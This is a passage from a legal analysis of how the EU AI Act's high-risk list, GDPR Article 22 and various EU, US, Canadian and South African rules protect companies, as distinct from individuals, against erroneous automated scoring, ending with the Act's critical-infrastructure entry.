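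| Supplier scoring | Choosing between companies | Choosing between freelancers or other self-employed people |
| Tender evaluation | Scoring the offers | In effect selecting or excluding a self-employed bidder in person |
| Selection for tax audit | Administrative checks on companies or individuals | Criminal investigations, if the use matches an entry, such as profiling suspects |

The draft guidelines exclude company scoring from point 5(b). They also exclude several related uses even when the borrower is an individual: monitoring credit exposure after the bank has lent the money, valuing collateral, and setting a price without assessing creditworthiness. Point 5(b) therefore covers neither a company nor an individual whose bank wrongly detects early signs of distress after lending. It does cover assessing an individual's creditworthiness for the original loan, but not a company's. A credit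 agency's system for scoring individuals is high-risk even if the agency passes the scores to lenders or landlords who make the decision. An agency that rates only companies does not have the duties for high-risk systems, although one mistaken rating may affect a company's dealings with every lender that buys it.

**Supplier scoring.** The car manufacturer's program is not covered because its suppliers are companies. If it chose between self-employed designers, it would probably fall within point 4(a), on recruitment and selection. Point 4 includes access to self-employment, which the Commission interprets broadly to include freelancers and service providers who depend on winning contracts. One of its examples is a platform that ranks self-employed people who offer household or other tasks to consumers. One reason the Commission gives for covering recruitment is that the people who choose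 have more power and information than the people who hope to be chosen. A manufacturer may have much the same advantage over a company with 60 employees, but point 4(a) applies only when the candidate is a natural person.

Adding data about a person to the supplier's score would not necessarily change the outcome. If the program also rated the honesty of the supplier's managing director, it would be profiling a person, but no entry covers choosing companies by their directors' character. If it calculated the director's personal credit score, point 5(b) would become relevant, though the manufacturer might argue, by analogy with the guarantor, that the company is the real subject.

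In tender evaluation, the Commission distinguishes between the offer and the bidder. A system that evaluates responses to a request for proposals is not high-risk merely because a self-employed person could submit one. This no longer holds if using the system amounts to selecting, excluding or evaluating the person instead of the proposal. The test is workable for the supply of steel bolts, but much less so for translation or consultancy, where the buyer may give most of the marks to a named individual's experience, and a sole consultant's proposal is hard to separate from the consultant. The distinction is made in a footnote, so providers have little guidance.

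Wrongly selecting a business for a tax audit can take up weeks of its time even if the inspectors find nothing. The law enforcement entries apply to tax and customs authorities only when they prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes. The draft places AI designed for ordinary compliance checks outside those entries because such checks are administrative. This exclusion covers individuals' tax returns as well as companies', so the gap is not specific to companies. The entry on public benefits does not fill the gap, because it is limited to natural persons and the Commission excludes both tax remission and companies' claims for reimbursement of costs.

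The same reasoning applies to a customs system in one of the Commission's examples, which rates consignments by their description, route and payment method. In certain cases, the system may also use the importer's earlier irregularities or links to criminal organisations and still fall outside the list. The boundary with criminal law can be uncertain because a member state's label for an offence is not conclusive, and courts also consider the nature of the offence and the severity of the penalty. A system built to find errors in VAT returns could therefore become high-risk if the authority also intends to use it for criminal investigations.

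### Entries that can benefit a company

A few entries in Annex III do not require the system to evaluate a natural person. Point 6(c) covers AI that law enforcement authorities use to judge the reliability of evidence in criminal cases. It also applies when the suspect is a company, for example if investigators use AI to check whether invoices have forged signatures. When it introduces the law enforcement entries, the Commission mentions risks to the fundamental rights of "natural and legal persons".

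Point 8(a) matters more for ordinary business disputes. It covers AI that helps a judicial authority to research and interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case, and similar systems in alternative dispute resolution. The Commission includes commercial arbitration bodies that settle disputes between businesses, if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. An arbitral award usually has such effects, but a purely voluntary agreement reached through mediation does not. If the supplier took the manufacturer to arbitration and the tribunal used AI to interpret the purchasing contract, that AI could be high-risk, but the program that led to the dispute would still not be. Competition authorities do not count as judicial authorities, so point 8(a) does not cover AI that they use to investigate a company.

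Under Article 86 of the Act, a person affected by a decision based on a high-risk system from Annex III also has the right to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right does not cover critical infrastructure systems. It applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 does not expressly exclude companies, so a company in arbitration might try to rely on it. Article 26, by contrast, requires deployers to tell only natural persons that they are subject to such a system.

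Article 85 allows any natural or legal person to complain to a market surveillance authority about a breach of the Act. The supplier could complain if it suspected that a vendor had declared a program to be for companies only but was also marketing it for sole traders. But scoring a company with a system outside Annex III does not breach the high-risk rules, and those rules would give the authority no power to correct the score.

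### Why GDPR Article 22 protects only individuals

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. An organisation may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. When the decision relies on contract or consent, the person can at least ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the outcome.

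Article 22 is broader than the AI Act's high-risk rules because it has no list of covered uses, but narrower in its treatment of human involvement. If a loan officer genuinely reconsiders each score, the decision is no longer solely automated and falls outside Article 22. The officer's involvement would not affect whether the system matches an Annex III entry, because the Commission classifies systems by intended purpose.

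A company cannot rely on Article 22 of the GDPR because the right belongs to a data subject, which Article 4(1) defines as an identified or identifiable natural person. Recital 14 confirms that the regulation does not cover data about legal persons, including a company's name, legal form and contact details. Article 22 has precedents in France's 1978 data protection law, which prohibited certain decisions about human behaviour based only on an automated profile, and in the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive, which contained a similar rule. Lawmakers were concerned that people judged by a profile would lose the chance to be heard as individuals. That concern applies poorly to a company, though a company may have equally good evidence that its profile is wrong.

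The difference between individuals and companies matters more now that the Court of Justice has strengthened individuals' rights. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a woman was refused a loan after a German credit agency gave her a poor score. The agency argued that only the lender had made a decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after a credit agency assessed her. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the agency had used her data to reach its result. A limited company could not make either claim under the GDPR, even if it had lost a contract worth millions.

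Some people connected with a company keep their own data protection rights. An owner who guarantees a loan can ask the bank for the personal data behind the check, even if the AI Act's credit entry does not apply. It is less certain whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies, because the bank formally refuses the company and the owner would have to show a sufficiently serious personal effect. The plumber has a stronger position, because the GDPR still treats business data as personal when they relate to an identifiable sole trader, even if the Commission keeps its example about such data. The supplier's 60 employees can rely on little in data protection law, because the score contains no information about them.

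### Companies' rights under the EU Charter

Companies have fundamental rights in EU law. The Charter of Fundamental Rights protects the freedom to conduct a business (Article 16), property (Article 17) and the right to an effective remedy (Article 47). In *DEB* (2010), the Court of Justice held that legal persons can in principle rely on Article 47 to obtain legal aid. The case involved a German energy company that had asked for aid because it could not afford to sue the state.

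EU data protection law gives companies only limited protection. *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) concerned the online publication of farm subsidies paid to a partnership and to an individual farmer. The Court of Justice held that a legal person can claim the EU Charter's protection of privacy and personal data only if its official title identifies one or more natural persons. The partnership met that test because it carried its owners' names, but it still lost because the Court considered the intrusion less serious for legal persons. The Court struck down the publication rules only for individuals. A company named after its founder could cite the case but would gain little, particularly since recital 14 of the GDPR excludes even a company's name from the regulation's scope.

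The Charter's other rights also change little for the dropped supplier. The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. The Court has allowed some of its provisions to apply directly between private parties, but mainly in employment cases on discrimination and paid leave. Article 16 may even favour the manufacturer, because in *Sky Österreich* (2013) the Court described the freedom to choose with whom to do business as part of freedom of contract. A court also could not easily use the Charter to add supplier scoring to Annex III.

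The Charter is more useful when the decision comes from a public authority. EU law largely governs VAT, so a tax authority that assesses a company for VAT must respect the company's rights of defence. In *Glencore Agriculture Hungary* (2019), the authority relied on evidence from proceedings against the company's suppliers. The Court held that the company must in principle have access to such evidence when the authority uses it against the company. If an AI system had produced part of that evidence, the company would have a good argument for access to it. A right to see the score that selected a company for an audit is harder to establish, because selection happens before the authority decides what the company owes. The Charter's protection is separate from the AI Act and does not change how the Act classifies the system.

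### Colorado: personal data and consumers

US states have set similar limits. Colorado's SB 26-189, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, covers technology that processes personal data to influence decisions about consumers. Both conditions exclude the supplier, because its delivery times and defect rates are not personal data and a manufacturer choosing between companies is not making a decision about a consumer.

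Mixed cases depend on the second condition. If a Colorado bank uses an owner's personal credit history to decide on a company's loan, the technology processes personal data, but the bank can argue that the decision is about the company. The EU has a similar problem with guarantors. The word "influence" makes the Colorado law broader than GDPR Article 22 in one way, because a decision need not be solely automated. This helps people whose bank keeps a loan officer involved, but not companies.

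Colorado's earlier AI law, SB 24-205 of 2024, also centred on individuals. It defined a consumer as an individual resident in the state and aimed to prevent algorithmic discrimination in areas such as employment, lending and housing. The two laws differ in design, but their rules on automated decisions protect individuals rather than companies.

### South Africa: a data protection law that includes companies

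South Africa's Protection of Personal Information Act of 2013 (POPIA) shows that data protection law need not be limited to human beings. It defines "person" to include both natural persons and juristic persons, the South African term for legal persons. Information about an identifiable, existing company can therefore be personal information, and the company is a data subject with its own rights. The company can ask an organisation what information the organisation holds about it and request correction of inaccurate records.

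South Africa's constitutional law made this easier. Section 8(4) of the Constitution gives juristic persons the rights in the Bill of Rights to the extent that the nature of the right and of the juristic person requires. In the *Hyundai* case (2000), which concerned the search of a company's premises, the Constitutional Court accepted that companies have a right to privacy, but said it is weaker than a human being's because companies do not have human dignity. Defenders of the EU's narrow scope rely on the same distinction, but the South African court used it only to decide how strong a company's protection should be.

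Section 71 of POPIA resembles GDPR Article 22. It generally prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing intended to profile a data subject's creditworthiness, reliability or other characteristics, if the decision has legal consequences for the data subject or substantially affects "him, her or it". A score that predicts whether a company will deliver on time comes close to a profile of its reliability. If a South African manufacturer's software automatically dropped a company as a supplier because of such a score, the company could plausibly claim that section 71 applied.

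The claim would still face several obstacles:

- The company would have to show that the decision was solely automated. A purchasing manager who considered the score with other evidence could take the case outside section 71.
- There is an exception for decisions connected with concluding or performing a contract. It applies if the data subject got what it requested under the contract, or if the organisation took appropriate measures to protect the data subject's interests. Those measures must include a chance to make representations and enough information about the underlying logic to do so.
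- Another exception covers decisions governed by a law or code of conduct that contains suitable safeguards.

Even the contract exception could help a supplier, because a manufacturer that refused the supplier's request could rely on the exception only if it offered the supplier information and a hearing. This is more than the AI Act or the GDPR requires. The supplier could then point out that the late deliveries in the data belonged to a different firm, although it would not be entitled to a contract or to a correct prediction.

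Section 99 of POPIA also allows a data subject to sue for damages over a breach of section 71, whether or not the organisation acted intentionally or negligently, though the Act provides several defences. The Information Regulator, which supervises the law, can order an organisation to comply, and the Act allows administrative fines of up to 10 million rand.

There is little evidence that companies benefit in practice. POPIA's main provisions took effect in July 2020, and organisations had a further year to comply. The regulator's best-known cases concern other matters, such as a fine of five million rand for the Department of Justice in 2023 after a security breach, and orders about unsolicited marketing. No company appears to have successfully challenged an automated score under section 71 in a reported decision. This may be because companies have obtained explanations privately, do not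 know that they have the right, or are rarely subject to solely automated decisions.

Switzerland's earlier data protection law used a similarly broad definition that covered legal persons, but the revised law, which took effect on 1 September 2023, protects only natural persons. The Swiss government argued for the change partly on the grounds that the protection had been of little practical importance to companies.

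## Protection for companies in credit, platform and administrative law

A company refused a loan by a US bank can demand specific reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibits lenders from discriminating against applicants, and its definition of an applicant includes corporations and partnerships. Regulation B, which implements the Act, adds notice requirements. Both apply whether a loan officer or a model made the decision, and neither exempts company scoring, as the AI Act's credit entry does. This is probably the strongest example of other law protecting companies.

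### Credit: reasons, but no right of correction

Regulation B gives business applicants somewhat less than consumers. Congress reduced the difference in the Women's Business Ownership Act of 1988, and what remains depends mainly on the applicant's revenue in the previous financial year:

| Duty of the lender | Revenue of $1 million or less | Revenue above $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Report the refusal | Within 30 days of a completed application | Within a reasonable time (30 days always qualifies) |
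| Give reasons | State them, or tell the applicant about the right to ask | Only if the applicant asks in writing within 60 days |
| Keep the records | 12 months | 60 days, or 12 months if the applicant asks in time |

The right-hand column also applies to trade credit, where a seller delivers goods now and accepts payment later, whatever the size of the buyer.

The supplier with 60 employees almost certainly earns more than $1 million a year. If an American bank refused it a loan, the bank would not have to tell the supplier that it could ask for reasons. A finance director who didn't know the rule might miss the 60-day deadline for asking, and the bank could then delete the file.

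If a company does ask for reasons, Regulation B requires the lender to give the principal ones. The lender cannot say merely that the applicant missed a qualifying score or fell short of internal standards. If it used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored. This is difficult with a model that has hundreds of interacting inputs, because different methods of attributing a score to its inputs can produce different lists of reasons. But even an imperfect list could show the supplier that the bank had counted another firm's unpaid invoices against it.

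The supplier could not make the bank correct the mistake, rerun the model or have a person review the result. If the bank broke the rules, the supplier could sue for its actual losses and for punitive damages of up to $10,000 in an individual case, but a bank that accurately explains a wrong decision has complied with the notice rules.

In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which is responsible for Regulation B, proposed two changes. The first was to remove the effects test, under which a neutral criterion can be unlawful because it disproportionately excludes a protected group. The test matters for companies because Regulation B also forbids lenders to hold the race or sex of a company's officers against it. A model without access to that information may still give lower scores to firms in trades or districts where women and minorities own many of the businesses. The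 second was to narrow lenders' duty to collect data about small business loans, which outsiders could use to detect such patterns. Neither proposal altered the notice rules in the table.

### Errors in a company's credit file

The right to correct a credit report comes from a different US law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which defines a consumer as an individual. When a lender refuses someone because of a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied the report. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors, and the agency normally has 30 days to investigate. A company has none of these rights over its own file. A lender that refuses a company may have to give the reason, such as late payment of bills, but does not have to name the agency that supplied the information. If the lender consulted an owner's personal report, the owner has these rights over that report.

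The Federal Trade Commission, the US regulator for consumer protection and competition, avoided this limit in a case against Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports on businesses. It relied on the general ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which protects businesses as well as individuals. According to the complaint, Dun & Bradstreet sold companies a product that would supposedly improve their reports by adding records of bills they had paid, then rejected many of the records they submitted. The Commission also alleged that companies had no clear and reliable way to get errors fixed.

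The settlement, which became final in 2022, required Dun & Bradstreet to refund some customers and offer a free dispute process, under which it must investigate a reported error or delete the disputed information. This gives companies something close to a consumer's right of correction and suggests that such a right is workable for business data. But the order binds only Dun & Bradstreet, and the general ban gives companies no right to sue. A firm with an error in another agency's file must therefore rely on that agency to correct it voluntarily or on the regulator to act.

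EU banking law contains one similar right to reasons, although most of its duties are owed to supervisors. Article 431 of the Capital Requirements Regulation requires banks to explain their rating decisions to small firms and other corporate loan applicants on request, in writing if asked. The article sets no deadline for the explanation and no standard for how specific it must be, and it gives companies no right to have a rating changed if they find a mistake in the explanation.

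### Suspending a seller, step by step

The EU's Platform-to-Business Regulation of 2019, in force since July 2020, goes further than any of these credit rules. It protects business users, meaning companies and self-employed people who offer goods or services to consumers through an online platform. Suppose a limited company sells replacement car parts on a marketplace, and the marketplace's fraud-detection model wrongly flags it. The regulation then works as follows:

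1. **Before any dispute.** The platform's terms must set out the grounds on which it may suspend or remove a seller. It must give at least 15 days' notice of changes to the terms, and the seller may end the contract before they take effect. Terms that break these rules are void.
2. **The suspension.** The platform must send a statement of reasons no later than the moment the suspension takes effect. The statement has to refer to the specific facts, including the content of any third party's complaint, and to the term on which the platform relies.
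3. **Closing the account.** If the platform wants to end the whole service, it must give the reasons 30 days in advance. The notice period does not apply to repeated breaches of the terms or where the law requires faster action.
4. **The complaint.** The seller can explain its side through a free internal complaints system. The platform must consider the complaint within a reasonable time and give an individual answer. If it withdraws the suspension, it must restore the account without undue delay.
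5. **Outside help.** The platform must name at least two mediators and pay a reasonable share of their costs. The seller can also go to court, and associations of business users can bring cases of their own. Each member state must ensure adequate enforcement.

The seller never has to show that an individual suffered harm or that the platform used AI. A fraud score alone would not satisfy step two, because the platform must state the facts that led to its decision. If the model flagged the seller because it shared an address with a known fraudster, the seller could point out that 40 other firms rent space in the same building.

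Companies have weaker protection against changes in ranking. Article 5 requires the platform to describe the main parameters that determine ranking and explain why some matter more than others, but not to disclose its algorithms or explain why a particular seller's ranking fell. A company that loses most of its sales through a lower ranking may therefore learn less about the reason than a company the platform suspends.

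The regulation is also limited in scope. Platforms with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets do not have to provide a complaints system or mediators. It does not cover marketplaces where businesses sell only to other businesses, so it would not help the dropped supplier even if the car manufacturer bought parts through such a marketplace.

AI shopping agents may also fall outside the platform rules. Göhsl explains in the University of Chicago's ProMarket that the definition of an online intermediation service requires the platform to have a contract with both the consumer and the business. An agent that browses the web for a customer can buy from a retailer without its provider having any contract with that retailer. If the agent wrongly learned to treat a shop as unreliable, the shop would lose sales without receiving a statement of reasons, and nobody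 would be obliged to hear its complaint. AI could therefore enlarge a gap in existing law, though Göhsl discusses the definition, not how often retailers lose business this way.

### Few complaints, and several explanations

These rights have had a limited effect so far. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) summarises a review from September 2023 that found early improvements in contract terms and complaint handling. But the review also found that many sellers and platforms did not know their rights and duties, compliance was insufficient, and authorities had received hardly any complaints.

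A lack of complaints may mean that sellers had few serious disputes, did not know where to complain, or feared upsetting a platform that brings in most of their customers. The review's findings on awareness support the second explanation but do not rule out the others.

More recent evidence suggests the opposite. Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands' *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus* reports growing awareness and a rising number of complaints. Some of the four governments have received a notable number of complaints about ranking and about platforms that favour their own products. The four governments give no figures and were arguing to keep the regulation, so this evidence is suggestive at best, although their authorities do handle the complaints.

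### The proposal to repeal the regulation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to repeal the Platform-to-Business Regulation as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend data protection, data-sharing and cybersecurity law. It proposed amendments to the AI Act separately. The Commission argues that two newer laws, the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, have overtaken most of the regulation. The Digital Markets Act restricts the conduct of "gatekeepers", the very large platforms that the Commission has designated. The Commission concludes that the older regulation is "only of residual relevance", and that removing overlaps would lower costs and let regulators concentrate on larger platforms.

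The Commission's case is stronger for some protections than for others:

| Protection | Platform-to-Business Regulation | Newer laws |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for a suspension | Specific facts and the relevant term | Similar where the platform objects to content as illegal or against its terms |
| Closing an account | 30 days' warning, with exceptions | Reasons, but no general notice period |
| Changed terms | 15 days' notice and a right to leave | Information about significant changes |
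| Ranking | Main parameters | Main parameters of recommender systems |
| Favouring the platform's own products | Any platform must disclose it | Gatekeepers must not do it |
| Clauses that stop sellers offering better terms elsewhere | Any platform must explain them | Gatekeepers must not use them |
| Complaints | Most conduct that affects the seller | Decisions about illegal content or breaches of terms |

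Under the Digital Services Act, a platform must disclose whether it used automated means to reach a decision, and it cannot decide a complaint by automated means alone. The Act protects legal persons as well as individuals who use a platform, so a limited company can have a person look at its case. GDPR Article 22 does not give companies that right.

That protection may not extend to every score, however. The Digital Services Act's duty to give reasons applies when a platform objects to information that the user has provided. The duty arguably does not cover a seller that posts accurate listings but loses its account because a model predicts late deliveries. The Platform-to-Business Regulation applies to the suspension whatever the reason for it.

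The four governments accept that parts of the regulation overlap with newer law, but they consider the loss of protection disproportionate to the small saving in paperwork. In their non-paper, they stress that most platforms are not gatekeepers, so a ban that binds only gatekeepers replaces little of a disclosure duty that binds every platform. They also want to keep enforcement close to the seller. The authority in the platform's home country usually leads under the Digital Services Act, and the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act, so the Dutch authority would be less useful to a small Dutch seller.

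Court of Justice rulings from May 2024 weaken the argument about enforcement. The Court held that a member state could not require platforms from other EU countries to register, file detailed information and pay a contribution to help it enforce the Platform-to-Business Regulation. The Commission cites the rulings to show that member states have little room to adopt national measures. National authorities can still act on individual complaints, but the Court has limited the requirements they can impose on platforms to support that work.

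The Commission's comparison is also weak where it treats a directive on representative actions as a substitute for the right of sellers' associations to sue. That directive protects the collective interests of consumers, and a company selling brake pads is not a consumer. The Commission acknowledges that the newer laws treat some restrictions differently, particularly for self-employed platform workers, so it proposed keeping the rules on suspension, complaints and enforcement until the end of 2032.

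Not all organisations that represent small firms oppose repeal. ACT, whose members include small app developers, calls it a positive step because newer laws have largely overtaken the regulation's objectives. Many associations of small and medium-sized businesses were more cautious in the Commission's 2025 consultation on the whole package. They asked the Commission not to change essential rules that had created a level playing field, though their comments were not specifically about this regulation. Small firms can have opposite interests here because a developer may run its own platform or depend on someone else's.

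### The Council's position of 21 October 2026

The member states moved away from full repeal well before they settled their position. The compromise text of 21 May, in the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), would amend the regulation instead. It keeps the main rules on contract terms, suspension, ranking, differentiated treatment, complaints and national enforcement (Articles 3, 4, 5, 7, 11 and 15). It deletes other articles, including those on mediation, lawsuits by associations, sellers' access to data and clauses that restrict sellers from making better offers elsewhere.

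The four governments had asked for nearly all of what the compromise keeps. The main provision they wanted but lost is the duty to explain restrictive clauses. The end of mediation and of lawsuits by associations may matter more to a suspended seller, because suing alone is expensive and can damage its relationship with the platform.

The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation amending Regulations (EU) 2016/1679* (2026), a note to ambassadors dated 1 June, reported convergence on these provisions. The Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note issued ten days later, kept the compromise and restored a three-yearly review of the remaining articles. The presidency evidently meant the surviving protections to last, since a recurring review makes little sense for rules about to expire.

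Ambassadors agreed the Council's negotiating position (document ST 14756/26) on 21 October, the day the Council of the EU announced it in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The position very probably retains the partial repeal, because the member states had largely converged on the issue by June and the late changes described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026) concerned trade secrets and the burden of data protection duties on small companies.

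The position is not law. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can start only when the European Parliament has its own position. Two parliamentary committees published a joint draft report on 25 June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By late October, members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and Rijo found no date for a vote. In March, EU leaders had called for agreement on all such packages before the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely for this one. The whole regulation stays in force until the institutions adopt a new law.

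Full repeal would also have left the Digital Markets Act without definitions of online intermediation services and search engines, which it takes from the older regulation. Göhsl saw this as a chance to rewrite them for AI agents. The Council's compromise keeps both definitions, which avoids the gap but also removes the pressure to update them.

### When a public body makes the decision

Companies can expect more protection when dealing with a government than with a private buyer, because public bodies generally have to act lawfully and justify their decisions. Two policies on government AI also count harm to organisations when they classify a system.

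Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal bodies that use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions about clients, a term that in Canadian government policy includes businesses. Before using a system, the body must assess the system's impact on a scale from one to four. The criteria include the economic interests of "individuals, entities, or communities". A system that decides whether companies get export permits could therefore be assigned a high impact level because of its effects on those companies.

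All affected clients should receive notice, an explanation and information about how to challenge the decision, and the duties increase with the level. At levels three and four, a human must make the final decision. The directive binds federal bodies as internal policy, not as a statute, so a company that wants a court to overturn the decision would usually have to rely on general administrative law, for example by arguing that the decision was unreasonable or unfair. Failure to follow the directive may support that argument but does not settle it.

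Memo M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, governs how US federal agencies use AI. It requires minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, which includes systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect an "individual or entity's" civil rights or access to credit, government programmes or critical services. A system that rejected small firms' applications for federal disaster loans would qualify, so the agency would have to test it beforehand, assess its impact, monitor it and train the staff who oversee it.

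Under the memo, a system can count as high-impact because of its effect on a company, but the company has no clear claim to an appeal because the provision on human review and appeals refers to affected individuals. Agencies may choose to offer companies an appeal, and other laws may require it. Neither policy binds private companies, but both show that an AI rule can be triggered by effects on organisations without listing every business use.

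Public purchasing law gives a losing bidder firmer rights. Under the EU's 2014 directive on public procurement, the authority must give a losing bidder its reasons within 15 days of a written request. A separate directive on remedies requires a review procedure and normally a pause before the authority signs the contract, so that a successful challenge can still change the result. If a city used the scoring program to reject the supplier's bid, the supplier could demand reasons and challenge the award, even though the AI Act's high-risk rules would not apply to the scoring.

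### When a private buyer drops a supplier

None of these protections covers the supplier in its dealings with the car manufacturer. The supplier did not apply for credit, it does not sell to consumers through a platform, and the manufacturer is not a public body. The supplier's position depends on the contract and the applicable national law.

A few national laws give companies some protection. In France, Article L. 442-1 of the Commercial Code makes a business liable for abruptly ending an established commercial relationship without enough written notice. A supplier dropped without notice after ten years could claim damages for the notice it should have had. The rule gives the supplier time to find other customers, but it does not oblige the buyer to give reasons or test its score. A buyer that gives 18 months' notice cannot be liable for giving too little.

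Germany's competition law offers another possible route, because some of the duties it places on dominant companies also apply to a business on which another company depends. If the supplier had no reasonable alternative customers and there was a clear imbalance of power between it and the manufacturer, it could argue that the manufacturer acted unfairly by ending the contract on the basis of a faulty score. The supplier would first have to prove its dependence, and the manufacturer could respond that it had ordinary commercial reasons. A parts maker with several customers would probably be unable to prove dependence.

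The claim that other law fills the gap therefore holds for certain relationships and not for companies in general. The table sets out what the supplier could demand, supposing that it met each regime's conditions:

| Regime or decision-maker | When it would apply | What the supplier could demand | What it could not demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | It seeks credit in the US | Notice of a refusal, and specific reasons if it asks within 60 days | Correction or human review |
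| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Never, for its own business file | Nothing | Access to the file or correction |
| Order against Dun & Bradstreet | That agency's report on it contains an error | A free investigation, or deletion | The same from other agencies |
| EU Capital Requirements Regulation | It seeks a loan from an EU bank | An explanation of its rating | A fixed deadline or a new rating |
| Platform-to-Business Regulation | It sells to EU consumers through a platform | Notice, reasons, complaint handling, main ranking parameters | The algorithm or a guaranteed place |
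| Canadian directive | A federal body uses automation to decide about it | Notice, an explanation and information about recourse | A statutory right to correct the score |
| Memo M-25-21 | A US agency uses high-impact AI to decide about it | Nothing directly, though the agency must test and monitor the system | A clear right to appeal under the memo |
| EU procurement law | It bids for a public contract covered by the directive | Reasons within 15 days, and a review | The contract itself |
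| Private buyer | The car manufacturer drops it | Whatever notice the contract or national law provides | In general, reasons, the score, correction or review |

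## When AI in power, water and digital networks counts as high-risk

Point 2 of Annex III covers AI used as a safety component in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. In practice it covers much less than this list of sectors suggests, although it seems to fit the grid operator's program better than any other part of the AI Act because it does not require a decision about a person. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 set a series of tests for whether a system falls under this point, and most forecasting software fails the first.

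### A direct safety function

Under the Act, a safety component is a part that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers the health and safety of people or property. For infrastructure, the draft guidelines narrow this considerably. Paragraph 180 requires the system to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. Under paragraph 184, it qualifies only if it does at least one of six things:

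- detect situations that may directly lead to physical harm
- detect a need for maintenance without which physical harm may follow
- prevent physical harm, for example by blocking an unsafe start
- limit physical harm by adjusting how the infrastructure works
- reduce the consequences, for example by triggering a safe stop
- control or supervise another system that performs a safety function

Paragraph 181 excludes systems that only support, inform, organise or optimise. Software that predicts the load on a network is therefore not high-risk, nor is a platform that only analyses traffic flow, even though the Commission accepts that such a platform may affect the availability of services. High-risk systems include an AI fire alarm controller in a cloud computing centre, a pressure sensor in a water system, a program that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water, and software that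 adjusts traffic lights.

Some of the examples are hard to reconcile with the six functions. Robots that patrol a heating plant fall outside the entry because they can only detect problems, yet detection appears twice in the list. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is also outside, because the existing safety systems work independently of it. By contrast, a real-time translation tool for transport staff is high-risk because it helps control centres and drivers understand each other. A translation error could cause an accident, but its link to the physical integrity of a road is no more direct than a demand forecast's link to a power cut.

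### Physical harm, cybersecurity and backups

Paragraph 185 of the draft excludes components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as an infringement of rights, or solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. Physical damage to property counts regardless of who owns it, so the entry gives companies some protection. For example, a system that prevents a transformer fire can qualify even if the only likely loss is the network company's transformer, but a system that only prevents lost production cannot.

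An aluminium smelter would be a difficult case. If its power fails for several hours, the metal solidifies in the production cells and can ruin them. That is physical damage, but the power network may be intact, and the Commission wants the AI to protect the network itself.

The physical test leaves out much of the economic reason for the entry. Recital 55 justifies the entry by economic disruption as well as danger to life and health, but under the Commission's filters, disruption without physical harm would not be enough to make a system high-risk. The Commission could defend this by noting that the recital joins the two reasons with "and".

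Systems used solely for cybersecurity are also outside the entry. Examples are a honeypot, which is a decoy that attracts attackers so that the defender can study or stop them, and a program that monitors a power grid's communication network for intrusions. A footnote in the guidelines' section on products limits this exclusion to infrastructure, so a cybersecurity component in a regulated product can still be a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that protects a lift from hackers could therefore be high-risk even though similar software protecting a grid is not. The EU has a separate cybersecurity law for infrastructure, which may explain the difference. BSA warns that paperwork could discourage firms from buying security tools, which is a reason to keep the exclusion.

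Under paragraph 186, anyone classifying a system should also consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. This makes sense because a fault is less dangerous if another device will catch it. But the provider classifies the system before selling it, and the backup belongs to the customer. The same type of pressure sensor might be sold to one waterworks with two independent alarms and to another with none. The paragraph also does not require anyone to test that the backup works, or that it does not depend on the same data as the AI.

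### Only formally identified operators

Finally, under paragraph 190 of the draft guidelines, AI in infrastructure is high-risk only if a critical entity identified by a member state uses it. These entities are identified under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 (the CER Directive), an EU law meant to keep essential services running. The directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify them, taking into account how many people rely on a service, how far other sectors depend on it and whether there are alternatives.

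The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) calls the combined conditions "a narrow gateway" and notes that the same system falls outside the entry if an operator without the designation deploys it. A small waterworks that its government has not designated could use the same AI as a city utility, with the same risk to each household, but neither the waterworks nor its vendor would have high-risk duties for that system.

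The Act's wording only weakly supports this filter. Article 3(62) borrows the CER Directive's definition of critical infrastructure, which covers assets, networks and systems necessary for an essential service. That definition does not require a member state to have identified the operator. The Commission's reading gives known operators more certainty, but a court might reject it.

Vendors also face a practical problem, because an operator may have to keep its status confidential. The Commission says vendors can choose to meet the high-risk requirements anyway, and operators can demand compliance when they buy, without explaining why. Protection therefore depends partly on how well the operator drafts its contracts.

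The entry also omits whole areas of infrastructure. Its electricity and gas provisions do not cover hydrogen or oil. It also excludes AI used as a safety component in nuclear energy production, although it could cover the electrical parts of a nuclear plant. Rail and aviation systems can qualify as high-risk only through the product route.

### The grid-imbalance forecast

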